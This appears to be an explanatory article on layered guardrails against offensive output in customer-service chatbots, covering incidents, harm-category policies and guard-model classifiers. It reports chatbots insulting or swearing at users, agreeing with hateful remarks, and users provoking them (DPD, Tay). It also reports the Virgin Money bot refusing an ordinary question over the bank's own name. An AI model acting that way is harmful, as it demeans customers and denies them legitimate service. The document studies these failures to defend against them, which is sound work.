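# Layered guardrails against offensive outputs in customer-facing chatbots

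## How a customer-service chatbot comes to say something offensive

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers questions from a company's customers or from people using a public service. Older chatbots match each question to an answer that staff wrote in advance, so they are often unhelpful but unlikely to produce anything offensive. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that writes replies by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Because an LLM writes new replies, it can answer questions that nobody foresaw, but it can also produce sentences that no one on the staff has read, and some of these are insulting, hateful or discriminatory.

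The deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to its customers, usually rents the model from another company but bears the consequences of its replies. Air Canada, for example, had to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds (Stanley and Lettie, 2024, *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*). In a survey by the research firm Gartner, only 27% of customers were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience (Gibson, 2026, *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*). Deployers therefore surround the model with guardrails, which are checks outside the answering model that can block, replace or redirect a message.

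### What goes into a reply

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different replies.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, the model learns to continue large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where people often insult each other. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) warned that models trained this way replicate and even amplify the derogatory associations in their data. In later stages, developers train the model to give polite, useful answers and to refuse harmful requests. This makes insults unlikely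 in most conversations, but the model can still produce them.

The deployer then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. These might give the chatbot a name, limit it to questions about parcels and forbid it to swear. Developers train their models to give these instructions more weight than a customer's messages, but the instructions are still text that makes some replies more likely and others less likely, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

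A badly chosen instruction can lead a chatbot to say offensive things. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update had left Grok "susceptible" to users' posts, including extremist ones. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the fault lay in an outdated passage of the system prompt. One of the instructions that The New Arab quotes was to "reply to the post just like a human". Grok is not a customer-service chatbot, but a deployer who asks for a chatty, human tone is giving a similar instruction.

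Many customer-service chatbots also draw on company documents, through a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. Search software first looks through the company's documents for the passages most relevant to her question. It then puts those passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the process as a formula:

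r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Here q is the customer's question, D is the retrieved documents, and i is the instruction, for example to answer only from the documents. The sign ⊕ is a template that joins these into one input, G is the model, and r is the reply. The company's rules, a page of its returns policy and a customer's abuse all enter the same calculation, so an offensive reply can start from any of them.

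### Offensive and discriminatory replies

Offensive output means insults, slurs, and hateful or sexual remarks. In February 2026, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao, an AI assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, for a festive New Year image. The image it produced had an obscenity about his mother where the greeting should have been (TechNode, *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user*, 2026).

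Dinan and colleagues use "offensive" as an umbrella term for toxicity, hate speech, abusive language and subtler slights, and stress that whether a remark offends depends on who hears it. One of their examples is a chatbot that read out a news story with the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is harmless to an adult but upsetting to a small child.

Discriminatory output gives a group of people worse content or worse service, and it can be polite. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help businesses with the city's rules. It wrongly told users that landlords may refuse Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes. The answer contained no rude words, but a landlord who acted on it would turn poor tenants away. Offensive and discriminatory output can overlap, as in a slur. A chatbot can also serve one group worse in ways that no single reply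 reveals, and a search for offensive words will not detect this.

### Provocation and assent

The best-documented way a chatbot comes to say something offensive is that a user asks it to. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was using the delivery firm DPD's online chat to trace a parcel. The chatbot could neither help him nor connect him with a person, so he started to play with it. The screenshots he posted, described in the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, show that he told it to recommend better delivery firms and to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred". It replied that DPD was "the worst delivery firm in the world", and it also wrote a haiku criticising the company. One of the posts about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours.

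DPD explained, "An error occurred after a system update yesterday." The firm added that it had used AI in its chat successfully for years, and it immediately switched off the AI part. By the following Monday the chatbot seemed to be back online, according to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

An update may well explain why the chatbot had become so compliant, but DPD did not say what the update changed, and the customer had asked the chatbot to swear. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the chatbot had written that it was barred from cursing, but cursed anyway when Beauchamp asked. The reply suggests that this rule was in the system prompt, and if so, the rule was not enough to prevent the swearing.

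Eight years earlier, users had provoked a Microsoft chatbot on a larger scale. Microsoft had designed Tay, a Twitter chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, to learn from the people it talked with, and some of them fed it racist material. Within 24 hours of its launch in March 2016, Tay was posting racist and sexist tweets, and Microsoft took it offline. The BBC's *Tay* reports the company's explanation that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a specific vulnerability. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not describe the vulnerability. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce already had some 40 million users and, by Lee's account, a good record, but that record was poor evidence of how Twitter users would treat Tay.

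Provoking Tay did more damage than provoking a typical customer-service chatbot would today, because Tay learned from its users and a few of them could change how it responded to everyone. If a model does not change between conversations, a provocation affects only the conversation in which it occurs, although, as DPD found, one screenshot can spread the result to a large audience.

A chatbot can also offend without producing an offensive sentence of its own. Dinan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2021, when most research on the subject concerned "chit-chat" programs trained on online conversations. They called the case in which the system itself generates the harmful content the instigator effect, and named it after Tay. The yea-sayer effect, in their terms, is the case in which a user writes something hateful and the system goes along with it. They named that one after ELIZA, an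 early chatbot that turned users' own phrases back on them. Their example is an exchange with Zo, another Microsoft chatbot: to the remark that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women:(". (A third effect in their scheme, the impostor, concerns dangerous advice in medical and other emergencies.)

The reply "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but vile as an answer to a racist statement, so a check that reads only the reply cannot detect the offence. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text of its own but still responded badly to abuse. They concluded that cleaner data can help keep a chatbot from instigating offence, but that a system must recognise what the user has just said to avoid agreeing with offensive statements. In *SafetyKit* (2022), the same team tested the measuring tools then available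 and found that the tools could estimate which systems were relatively safer but still had several shortcomings.

Models have changed greatly since then, and newer evidence on how readily they agree with users is mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight LLMs on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models affirmed the behaviour in 42% of the cases where human readers had judged it inappropriate. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared each model's reply to a user's opinion with its separate evaluation of that opinion. The replies leaned towards agreement or taking no position, but the models rarely or never switched from disagreement to agreement.

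Neither study covers hateful remarks, which developers specifically train their models to handle, so the 42% figure should not be applied to slurs. If the pattern does extend to slurs, a deployer should expect fewer replies like Zo's and more that politely fail to object, which may be little better for a customer from the group under attack.

### Retrieved text and unprompted insults

A chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can say something offensive even when the customer has no ill intent. A company's document store may hold product reviews, forum posts or old complaint emails, and some of those contain abuse. If the search software retrieves such a passage, the model may repeat it. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) says that a model will likely reproduce biased language or harmful stereotypes in its documents and may amplify them. It also notes that an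 attacker can plant such text.

An and colleagues studied a related problem, how retrieved documents affect models' answers to harmful questions. They put 5,592 such questions to eleven LLMs, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages, and had a classifier judge the answers. Eight of the eleven gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and was 31.5% when at least one of the five retrieved passages was itself unsafe.

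More surprisingly, the same model still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the passages were harmless. Unsafe passages turned up in only about one search in twenty, so most of the unsafe answers came from harmless passages. Sometimes the model misused the information in them, and sometimes it added material from its own training despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources differs too much from the situations in which the model learned to refuse. The effect depended heavily on the model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

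Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes more cleanly. They skipped the search step and gave five open models one of three sets of documents: a set that included the harmful answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or a set on unrelated, innocent subjects. Every model was least safe when the documents included the answer and safest when they were unrelated, so the length of the input cannot be the cause. With documents on the same topic, three models were no less safe than usual, one was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. The earlier finding about harmless documents therefore seems to hold for only some models.

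These results apply only partly to customer service, because just 33 of the 346 questions in the newer test concern hate speech or hate crimes, the models are small, and customers rarely ask a company's chatbot for things like bomb-making instructions. But a model that behaves well without documents may still behave badly with them, so a deployer learns little from testing the model alone and has to test it with the company's own documents attached.

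Some offensive replies have no visible cause. In January 2026, a user asked Tencent's Yuanbao assistant for help with computer code and got the replies "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?". The user said the requests contained nothing prohibited or sensitive, The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026) reports. Tencent apologised, found no sign in its logs that a human had written the replies, and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". It also said the malfunction was unrelated to anything users had done, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026).

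The explanation is plausible given how an LLM picks its tokens. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, so very improbable replies do turn up. But this user received insults twice within two hours, which is hard to attribute to chance alone, so something in the conversations had probably raised the odds. The obscene New Year greeting a month later also came after several requests for changes, and that time Tencent did blame abnormal output over multiple turns of conversation.

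### Where a deployer can step in

Stanley and Lettie of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, conducted the widest survey of such failures. In June 2024 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for the words "chatbot" and "LLM". They found 135 incidents and kept the 52 in which a system had conversed with a user and its output had caused harm or could have. They sorted the failures into ten risk categories. Seven cover what the chatbot writes, including false information, leaked data, toxic content and biased statements, and the other three cover chatbots that present themselves as people or companions.

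Twelve of the 52 incidents are classed as toxic and disrespectful content, including those involving Tay and DPD. DPD's is the only one of the twelve that involves a company's customer-service chatbot; the rest come from general assistants, social chatbots and research models. The category of biased statements contains no incidents from the database, so the authors filled it from other literature. Biased service is not necessarily rare, though. The database collects news stories, and a swearing chatbot is more newsworthy than one that quietly gives some customers worse answers. For the same reason, the incidents illustrate some of the ways chatbots go wrong, but their counts can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

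Stanley and Lettie then identified six points where a deployer can intervene between a customer's message and the reply on the screen. They also gathered 30 measures, most of which apply at one of those points. The table lists the measures they link to toxic and disrespectful replies.

| Point of intervention | What a deployer can do there |
|---|---|
| Input processing | Reject problematic messages, or strip offensive words from them |
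| Intent matching | Answer sensitive questions with text approved in advance, or with tightly constrained prompts |
| Content generation | Write better instructions, clean the source documents, have people attack the system to find its weaknesses |
| Automated review | Check the reply with a guardrail, or have software try to improve it |
| Human review | Have a human agent handle the reply with the LLM's help |
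| Presentation to the user | Offer controls, such as a restart button, for a conversation that has gone wrong |

The two authors link only one measure, the guardrail on outputs, to all ten risk categories. These links are weaker evidence than they may look. The authors drew one wherever they found somebody using a measure against a risk, or could explain to each other why it might help. They did not measure how much harm any measure prevents.

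Each protective step in such a series is called a layer. The model's training to refuse is one layer, a check on the customer's message is another, and a check on the reply is a third. The usual comparison is to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which the psychologist James Reason used to explain accidents in medicine and other complex systems. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. If the input check misses a message meant to provoke an offensive reply, the model may still refuse, and if it doesn't, the output check may stop the reply.

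*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in Reason's version, the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. This fits Yuanbao's unprompted insults fairly well, but it fits the DPD case less well because the customer was looking for a way through and could keep rephrasing until he found one. Adding more checks also helps less if they tend to miss the same outputs, as they may when they have learned from similar examples.

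## Harm categories: writing down what the chatbot must not say

A check on messages or replies needs a more exact instruction than "block anything offensive". When Tencent's Yuanbao told a user to "Get lost", the reply was rude, but whether a guardrail should have stopped it depends on whether the deployer counts rudeness as harm. Deployers settle such questions in a written policy that divides unwanted content into harm categories, such as hate or harassment, and defines each one. A harm classifier is a program that applies these definitions to a message and outputs whether it falls into a category, or the probability that it does.

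The policy matters well before the classifier is used, because most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and people disagree about what is offensive. The industry association MLCommons faced this problem when it built AILuminate, a benchmark that sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts and grades it by the share of replies that break the rules. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe how three people labelled each sampled reply and the majority decided. The labellers were told to follow the policy regardless of their own beliefs, but the team still concluded that clearer guidelines were needed.

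Error rates also depend on the policy. A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful messages it lets through, so calculating it requires first deciding which messages are harmful. Two classifiers with the same 5% miss rate may let through quite different messages.

### The parts of a policy

A category's definition matters more than its name, because organisations use the same name for different things. In AILuminate, a reply is hateful if it demeans or dehumanises people on the basis of "their sensitive, personal characteristics". These do not include profession, political affiliation or criminal history, so a chatbot that calls a customer an idiot has not broken this rule.

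A policy must also say whether the classifier should judge a text by itself or in context. AILuminate's labellers judge only the reply, but they read the prompt too, so they can catch a reply that merely agrees with a racist statement.

The next step is to list the protected groups. OpenAI, whose moderation service checks text for other companies, defines hate as content that targets people by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about any other group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Age is not on the list, so a remark that old people should not be hired would be harassment under OpenAI's definition, but Microsoft gives a nearly identical remark as an example of hate.

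Exceptions cover cases where forbidden words do no harm. Under AILuminate's rules, a character in a story may say things that the chatbot may not, and a reply may present hateful views for educational or documentary purposes if it portrays the victims respectfully. It is harder to write rules for reclaimed words, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection or pride. The definitions that MLCommons, Microsoft and Amazon publish make no exception for them. A deployer can write one, but a classifier will struggle to apply it because a chat message seldom reveals who is speaking.

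Many policies also grade content by severity. Microsoft uses four levels: safe, low, medium and high. "I hate you! You are so stupid" is low, the remark about old people is medium, and a call to wipe out an ethnic group is high. The deployer then sets a threshold, and content at or above that level is flagged.

The names of these settings can mislead. At Microsoft, a "high" threshold flags only the most severe content, while at Amazon's cloud business AWS, a "high" filter strength is the strictest setting. Microsoft's levels refer to severity, but AWS's refer to the classifier's confidence that the content is harmful, according to *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a vicious one in unfamiliar slang. A deployer who moved from Microsoft to AWS and kept everything on "high" would go from the loosest active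 filter to the tightest. Microsoft's own documentation mistakenly calls the low threshold, which flags the most content, the "least restrictive setting".

Finally, the policy must specify an action for each flag. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests filtering the content, sending it for review or intervening with the user's account. AWS customers can block a message and show prepared text instead, or only record the detection. The right action depends on who wrote the message. A company may want to block every swear word in its chatbot's replies, but a customer who swears about a lost parcel probably needs a human agent.

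### Four lists compared

The table shows where four current lists put the kinds of content that matter most for a customer-service chatbot. AILuminate is a benchmark, while Microsoft's Azure filters and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails are cloud services that deployers can switch on. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* gives Amazon's definitions. Roblox Guard is a guard model, a language model trained specifically to classify harmful content. The games platform Roblox built it around its own 25 categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists them.

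| Content | AILuminate | Azure | Bedrock | Roblox Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a protected group | Hate | Hate and Fairness | Hate | Discrimination, Slurs, and Hate Speech |
| Insult unrelated to a protected trait | Allowed under the definition of Hate | Hate and Fairness | Insults | Threats, Bullying, and Harassment |
| Swearing | No category | Sexual, as "vulgar content" | Separate word list | Profanity |
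| Sexual content | Sexual Content, limited to pornography and erotic chat | Sexual | Sexual | Romantic and Sexual Content |

Deployers set one threshold per category, so they can't filter two kinds of content differently if both fall in the same category. Suppose a company wants to tolerate "you are so stupid" from angry customers but block mild racial stereotypes. Azure rates both as low-severity hate, so no threshold will block only the stereotypes. In Bedrock, the company can set separate thresholds for hate and insults.

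Azure's sexual category causes similar trouble for a clothes shop. Microsoft's examples of low-severity sexual content include a comment that soft pyjamas with a built-in bra make the writer feel sexy. That could be an ordinary product review, but a shop that sets the threshold low enough to catch mild vulgarity may block it. AILuminate avoids part of this problem by treating sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, which deployers may leave out where such content does no harm.

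Profanity is the most surprising gap, given that a swearing chatbot embarrassed DPD. A chatbot could swear in every reply and still earn AILuminate's top grade. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists 13 categories for OpenAI's service, and profanity is not among them. An older Microsoft service classified profanity, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, but its successor has the broader categories instead. Amazon offers a ready-made list of profanities alongside its harm categories, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A deployer who relies on the standard categories alone may have nothing to stop the chatbot from swearing.

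None of the four lists has a category for a chatbot that criticizes its own company, as DPD's did. More seriously, none covers a chatbot that serves some groups worse than others. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark leaves out bias because detecting it requires a longer context or repeated interactions.

The false answer that New York City's chatbot gave about housing vouchers falls into this gap. AILuminate has a category for legal advice, but a reply passes if it includes a disclaimer, and the labellers are told not to check whether the advice is true. The city's wrong answer would have passed if it had suggested consulting a lawyer.

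### A customer quotes a slur

Suppose a customer complains to a delivery firm's chatbot that the driver called her a racial slur, which she spells out, and told her to go back where she came from. The chatbot drafts a reply that repeats the slur, saying it is sorry the driver called her that and will pass the complaint on.

One firm's policy forbids slurs and demeaning remarks about ethnic groups wherever they appear, so both the customer's message and the chatbot's reply violate it. Another firm's policy forbids only expressing contempt for a group, and exempts people who quote such remarks to report or condemn them. Both texts are acceptable under that policy because the customer is reporting abuse and the chatbot is confirming what she reported.

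Actual lists are less clear. Microsoft's rules place slurs in "media with a direct quote" at low severity. If a classifier rates the complaint the same way, a low threshold blocks it and a medium one lets it through. AWS defines hate as content that insults or dehumanises people on the basis of an identity, with no exception for quotation, so the result depends largely on how the classifier interprets the quoted words. AILuminate's rules do not apply to the customer's message. The chatbot's reply would probably pass because it demeans nobody, although the written exceptions mention stories, education and documentation but not complaints.

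If a firm blocks a message from a customer who has just suffered racist abuse by a driver, the customer learns that the chatbot can't discuss it, and the firm may never hear about the driver. This is a strong reason for the input filter to allow such messages.

The case for letting the chatbot repeat the slur is much weaker. The customer gains nothing from reading it again, and a screenshot of the reply would look terrible without the rest of the conversation. Pranksters could also exploit the exception by inventing a rude driver and asking the chatbot to repeat the complaint word for word.

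The best policy for this case therefore has different rules for messages and replies. It allows the customer to quote a slur but forbids the chatbot to repeat it, so the reply says "a racist slur" instead. Bedrock already lets deployers choose different filter levels for messages and replies. The firm could also use a flag on the incoming message to send the complaint, unedited, to a human agent.

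### Adapting a general list

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, recommends three steps for turning a general list of risks into an organisation's own. The organisation first collects risks from existing frameworks and the laws that apply to it. It then considers how each risk would show up in its own application, and whether it could accept that. Finally, it checks the list with its legal, product, technical and compliance staff.

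The middle step can change the list considerably. The team suggests that a maker of aircraft parts may not worry about hateful content, but a wrong technical answer from its chatbot could be dangerous. For a social media companion, hateful content is the greater concern, and wrong technical answers matter less.

Goh and colleagues also warn against too much detail. An organisation should divide a category only if it would respond differently to the parts. GovTech splits hateful content in two for this reason. Derogatory statements and stereotypes might lead to a warning, and calls for violence to an immediate ban. The agency takes its protected characteristics, such as age, nationality, sex and marital status, from Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act. A deployer that does the same can point to the law to explain why its list includes some groups and not others.

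The resulting policy has three broad parts. "Undesirable content" includes hate, insults, sexual content, violence and self-harm. "Specialised advice" covers legal, financial and medical questions, because users may trust a government chatbot too readily. The policy also includes "political content", which few commercial lists would, because the public service has to remain neutral. GovTech can apply the categories selectively, so a chatbot that teaches biology does not have to avoid medical topics.

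Even carefully defined categories can overlap. GovTech's example of an insult is "Her chest so flat like changi airport", written in the style of Singlish, Singapore's local form of English. The policy limits insults to remarks that do not refer to a legally protected trait. But sex is a protected trait in Singapore, and the policy counts references to body parts as sexual content, so a labeller could reasonably put the remark in any of three categories.

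In an internal pilot, the agency used its policy to test two chatbots it was about to release to the public. The testers wrote or collected 1,600 basic prompts and turned them into 33,600 harder ones by inserting them into templates for known attacks. The team reports that the tests revealed risks early enough for developers to fix them, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident in them. It doesn't publish the chatbots' scores or compare its policy with a general one. The pilot therefore shows that an organisation can write and use its own categories, but not how much harm this prevents.

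The framework also uses refusals as a practical proxy for safety. This works for prompts that no chatbot should answer, but in the delivery example it would count a refusal to discuss the driver's racism as a success. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that safety scores do not measure usefulness and that organisations must test for it separately.

### How badly general categories transfer

Researchers usually measure how well a classifier applies a policy with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. The formula is:

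F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful messages, and a classifier flags 50 messages, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 53%. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

Nandwana and colleagues tested seven models on 2,872 exchanges in which Roblox staff had tried to provoke a chatbot. Policy experts had labelled the replies according to Roblox's detailed rules. The guard models that other organisations had built did badly:

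| Model | F1 on Roblox's policy |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o (a general model from OpenAI) | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard | 79.6% |

Four models scored below 30%. A program that flagged every reply would have scored 47%, because 892 of the 2,872 replies broke the rules. A model that scores below 30% must have missed most of the violations, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones.

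The same models do far better on BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled replies, where WildGuard scored 84.4% and BingoGuard 86.4%. A deployer who chose one of them for its published scores would greatly overestimate how well it performs on a policy like Roblox's.

These results show that a guard model can't be relied on to enforce a company's unusual rules, which for many deployers include a rule against swearing. They don't show that the models fail to detect hate. Only about 30% of the violations fall under hate, harassment, profanity or sexual content, and many of the rest are things that few other companies forbid, such as naming political figures or directing users to another website. Nandwana and colleagues give one score for the whole test, so the models may have caught most of the slurs and missed nearly everything else.

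*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a test built from 2,275 prompts and replies about finance, medicine and law, in which technical terms often conceal the harm. One prompt asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk.

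OpenAI's moderation service scored an F1 of 0.5% on the prompts, Microsoft's scored 14.1%, WildGuard scored 84.4%, and the team's own guard model, ExpGuard, scored 93.3%. The two cloud services probably scored so low because their categories barely cover fraud or bad professional advice, which make up much of this kind of harm. WildGuard's score is evidence that a general guard model can handle unfamiliar jargon if its categories are broad enough.

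ExpGuard's lead over the others is less informative because the researchers generated its training examples and its test in much the same way. The specialised training examples helped mainly with judging prompts. When the researchers removed them, ExpGuard's score on prompts fell to 85.3%, while its score on replies fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%.

The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Three language models assigned each example to one of 13 categories, and the team kept it only if at least two chose the same category. The team discarded even an example that all three classed as harmful if one labelled it violence, another harassment and the third hate speech. Real customers' messages can fit more than one category, so a classifier may make more mistakes on them than on the test.

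### Implied and culture-bound offence

Critics argue that fixed categories reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. AILuminate is a good example, since Ghosh and colleagues admit that its rules were written in American English, in line with US cultural norms, and without a period for public comment. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 experts, calls for broader harm categories and a greater say for the communities that AI harms most.

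Implied offence is hard to detect even within one culture. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer with a foreign name that people from her part of town often find loans hard to manage. The reply contains no slur or explicit insult, and a classifier could easily accept it as financial advice. A broad definition of hate might cover it, but only if the classifier recognises what the reply implies about her.

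Defenders of written policies reply that a deployer can rewrite them. OpenAI points out that this is slow with a traditional classifier, because changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining. Some newer models take the policy as input at run time, along with the message to be judged. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such model, for which deployers write their own categories, definitions and thresholds. The guide *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends that a policy for it contain an instruction, definitions, criteria for violations and a few borderline examples. With such a model, the delivery firm could add its rule about quoted slurs and use it the same day.

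Supplying the categories along with each reply does not work equally well with every model. Nandwana and colleagues trained a version of Roblox Guard without the artificial examples they had generated from Roblox's policy. It scored only 20.3% on the company's test, even though it was given the categories. Most of Roblox Guard's success on this policy therefore came from training on those examples, which weakens the team's claim that the model adapts to new policies. GPT-4o, a much larger model that was not trained on them, scored 66.3%, and newer general models probably do better still. A deployer who wants to rewrite the rules often should choose a model that follows unfamiliar instructions well, even if it is slower or more expensive than a small guard model.

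Even with a good model, somebody has to notice what the policy lacks. *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a post that introduces ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, names writing accurate, consistent definitions as one of the biggest challenges for developers. People with local knowledge can help. For the AILuminate benchmark, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 2,000 Hindi test prompts about hate and sex-related crimes, because the benchmark's main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. A deployer could collect examples for its policy in the same way.

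The critics are therefore right about any list that a deployer adopts unchanged, but a policy can cover much of the culture-bound offence they describe if someone who recognises that offence helps write it. Implied offence will remain harder to cover, because nobody can list every insinuation and the classifier has to infer those the policy leaves out. Deployers should also keep a set of earlier messages and retest them after every policy change, since a new sentence that catches a racist insult may also catch a complaint that quotes it.

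## Harm classifiers: how they score a message and where they err

A harm classifier checks each message against the deployer's rules, such as a ban on slurs, so the system can enforce them. Deployers can choose from four kinds: word lists, small models trained on labelled examples, guard models, and general LLMs given the policy in their prompt. A word list only detects whether a message contains a match. The other three can output a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer sets the score at which the system blocks a message.

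### Word lists and patterns

The simplest classifier compares a message with a list of forbidden words. Patterns let one entry also catch variant spellings, such as a swear word with an asterisk in it. The check takes almost no time, and staff can see exactly why it flagged a message. It works well for enforcing a rule that the chatbot must never swear, which many standard category lists leave out.

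But matching words ignores what they mean in context. In January 2025 David Birch, a financial technology commentator, posted a screenshot of a chat in which he had asked the bank Virgin Money whether he could merge two savings accounts. The chatbot replied, "Please don't use words like that," and warned that it would not continue the chat if he did. According to Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, it had apparently treated "virgin", part of the bank's own name, as an insult.

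The bank apologised and removed the chatbot, an older one that did not run on the bank's newer models. It said there was "more at work than just single word exception" but did not explain what, so a plain word list may not have been the whole cause. Either way, testing a few ordinary questions would probably have exposed the fault, because customers often type the bank's name.

*EGS* (2026), a paper on safeguards for educational chatbots, shows how to build a list more carefully. The team ranked candidate terms by a risk score, kept the top 5%, and had experts remove unsuitable terms and add missing ones, which left 350. The high-scoring candidates included "hate speech" and "commit crimes". Keeping those terms would have prevented a pupil from asking how free speech differs from hate speech. A bank or a delivery firm needs to check a list against its own customers' vocabulary in the same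 way.

A word list, however carefully written, can't catch an insult that contains no forbidden word, such as a hint that people from a customer's part of town can't manage loans.

### Small trained classifiers

Small classifiers learn from labelled examples. Many are encoders, language models that read a whole text at once and output numbers instead of sentences. Training adjusts the model until its score is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the rest. The model can learn that "kill" is harmless in a question about computer programs and threatening in other contexts if the examples include both uses.

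In the traditional design each category has its own fixed output, so a new category means retraining. GLiGuard, which the company Fastino Labs released in May 2026, takes the categories as part of its input instead. It has 0.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while most guard models have several billion. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, explain how it works. The input starts with the name of each category, behind a special marker, and the text to be checked comes after them. The encoder relates every part of the input to every other part, so the marker for a category such as hate picks up information about how the text bears on hate. A small network converts that information into a number s, and a standard function turns s into a probability:

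p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In a single pass, GLiGuard scores a message on 14 harm categories and gives an overall safety verdict. It flags each category whose probability p is at least 0.5, and classifies the whole message as unsafe if it flags any category.

That last rule raised GLiGuard's F1 score from 93.4% to 97.7% on a set of unambiguously harmful prompts. But on OpenAI's moderation test, which has more borderline material, it lowered the score from 73.0% to 69.0%, probably because it added false alarms.

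### One message through a guard model

A guard model is an LLM, so it outputs its verdict as text. Researchers still use Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2024, as a baseline. If a user writes "I forgot how to kill a process in Linux, can you help?" and the chatbot explains the command, a crude word list might block the exchange because it contains "kill".

Before the chatbot's reply goes out, software copies the exchange into the template set out in Meta's *Llama Guard 3*. The template starts with the task of checking the chatbot's messages for unsafe content. The policy follows as a numbered list of categories, in which hate is S10, and then the conversation and an instruction to judge only the last message. The classifier must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the message is unsafe, list the violated categories on the second.

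The template includes the user's question so that the guard can catch a reply that merely agrees with a racist remark. To check an incoming message, the deployer leaves out the chatbot's reply.

The guard then computes a raw score z for every token it could write next, as any LLM does, and converts these scores into probabilities:

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / Σ e^(z_v)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using this probability at the first token of the answer as the message's score. LuisVasquezBSC's *Tutorial*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calculates a value of about 0.00004 for the Linux exchange.

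Finally, the software compares the score with the deployer's threshold. A score of 0.00004 passes at any sensible threshold. A reply that scored 0.3 would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.1. A deployer who ignores the probability and reads only the word the guard outputs is in effect using a threshold of about 0.5, since the guard normally outputs the more probable word.

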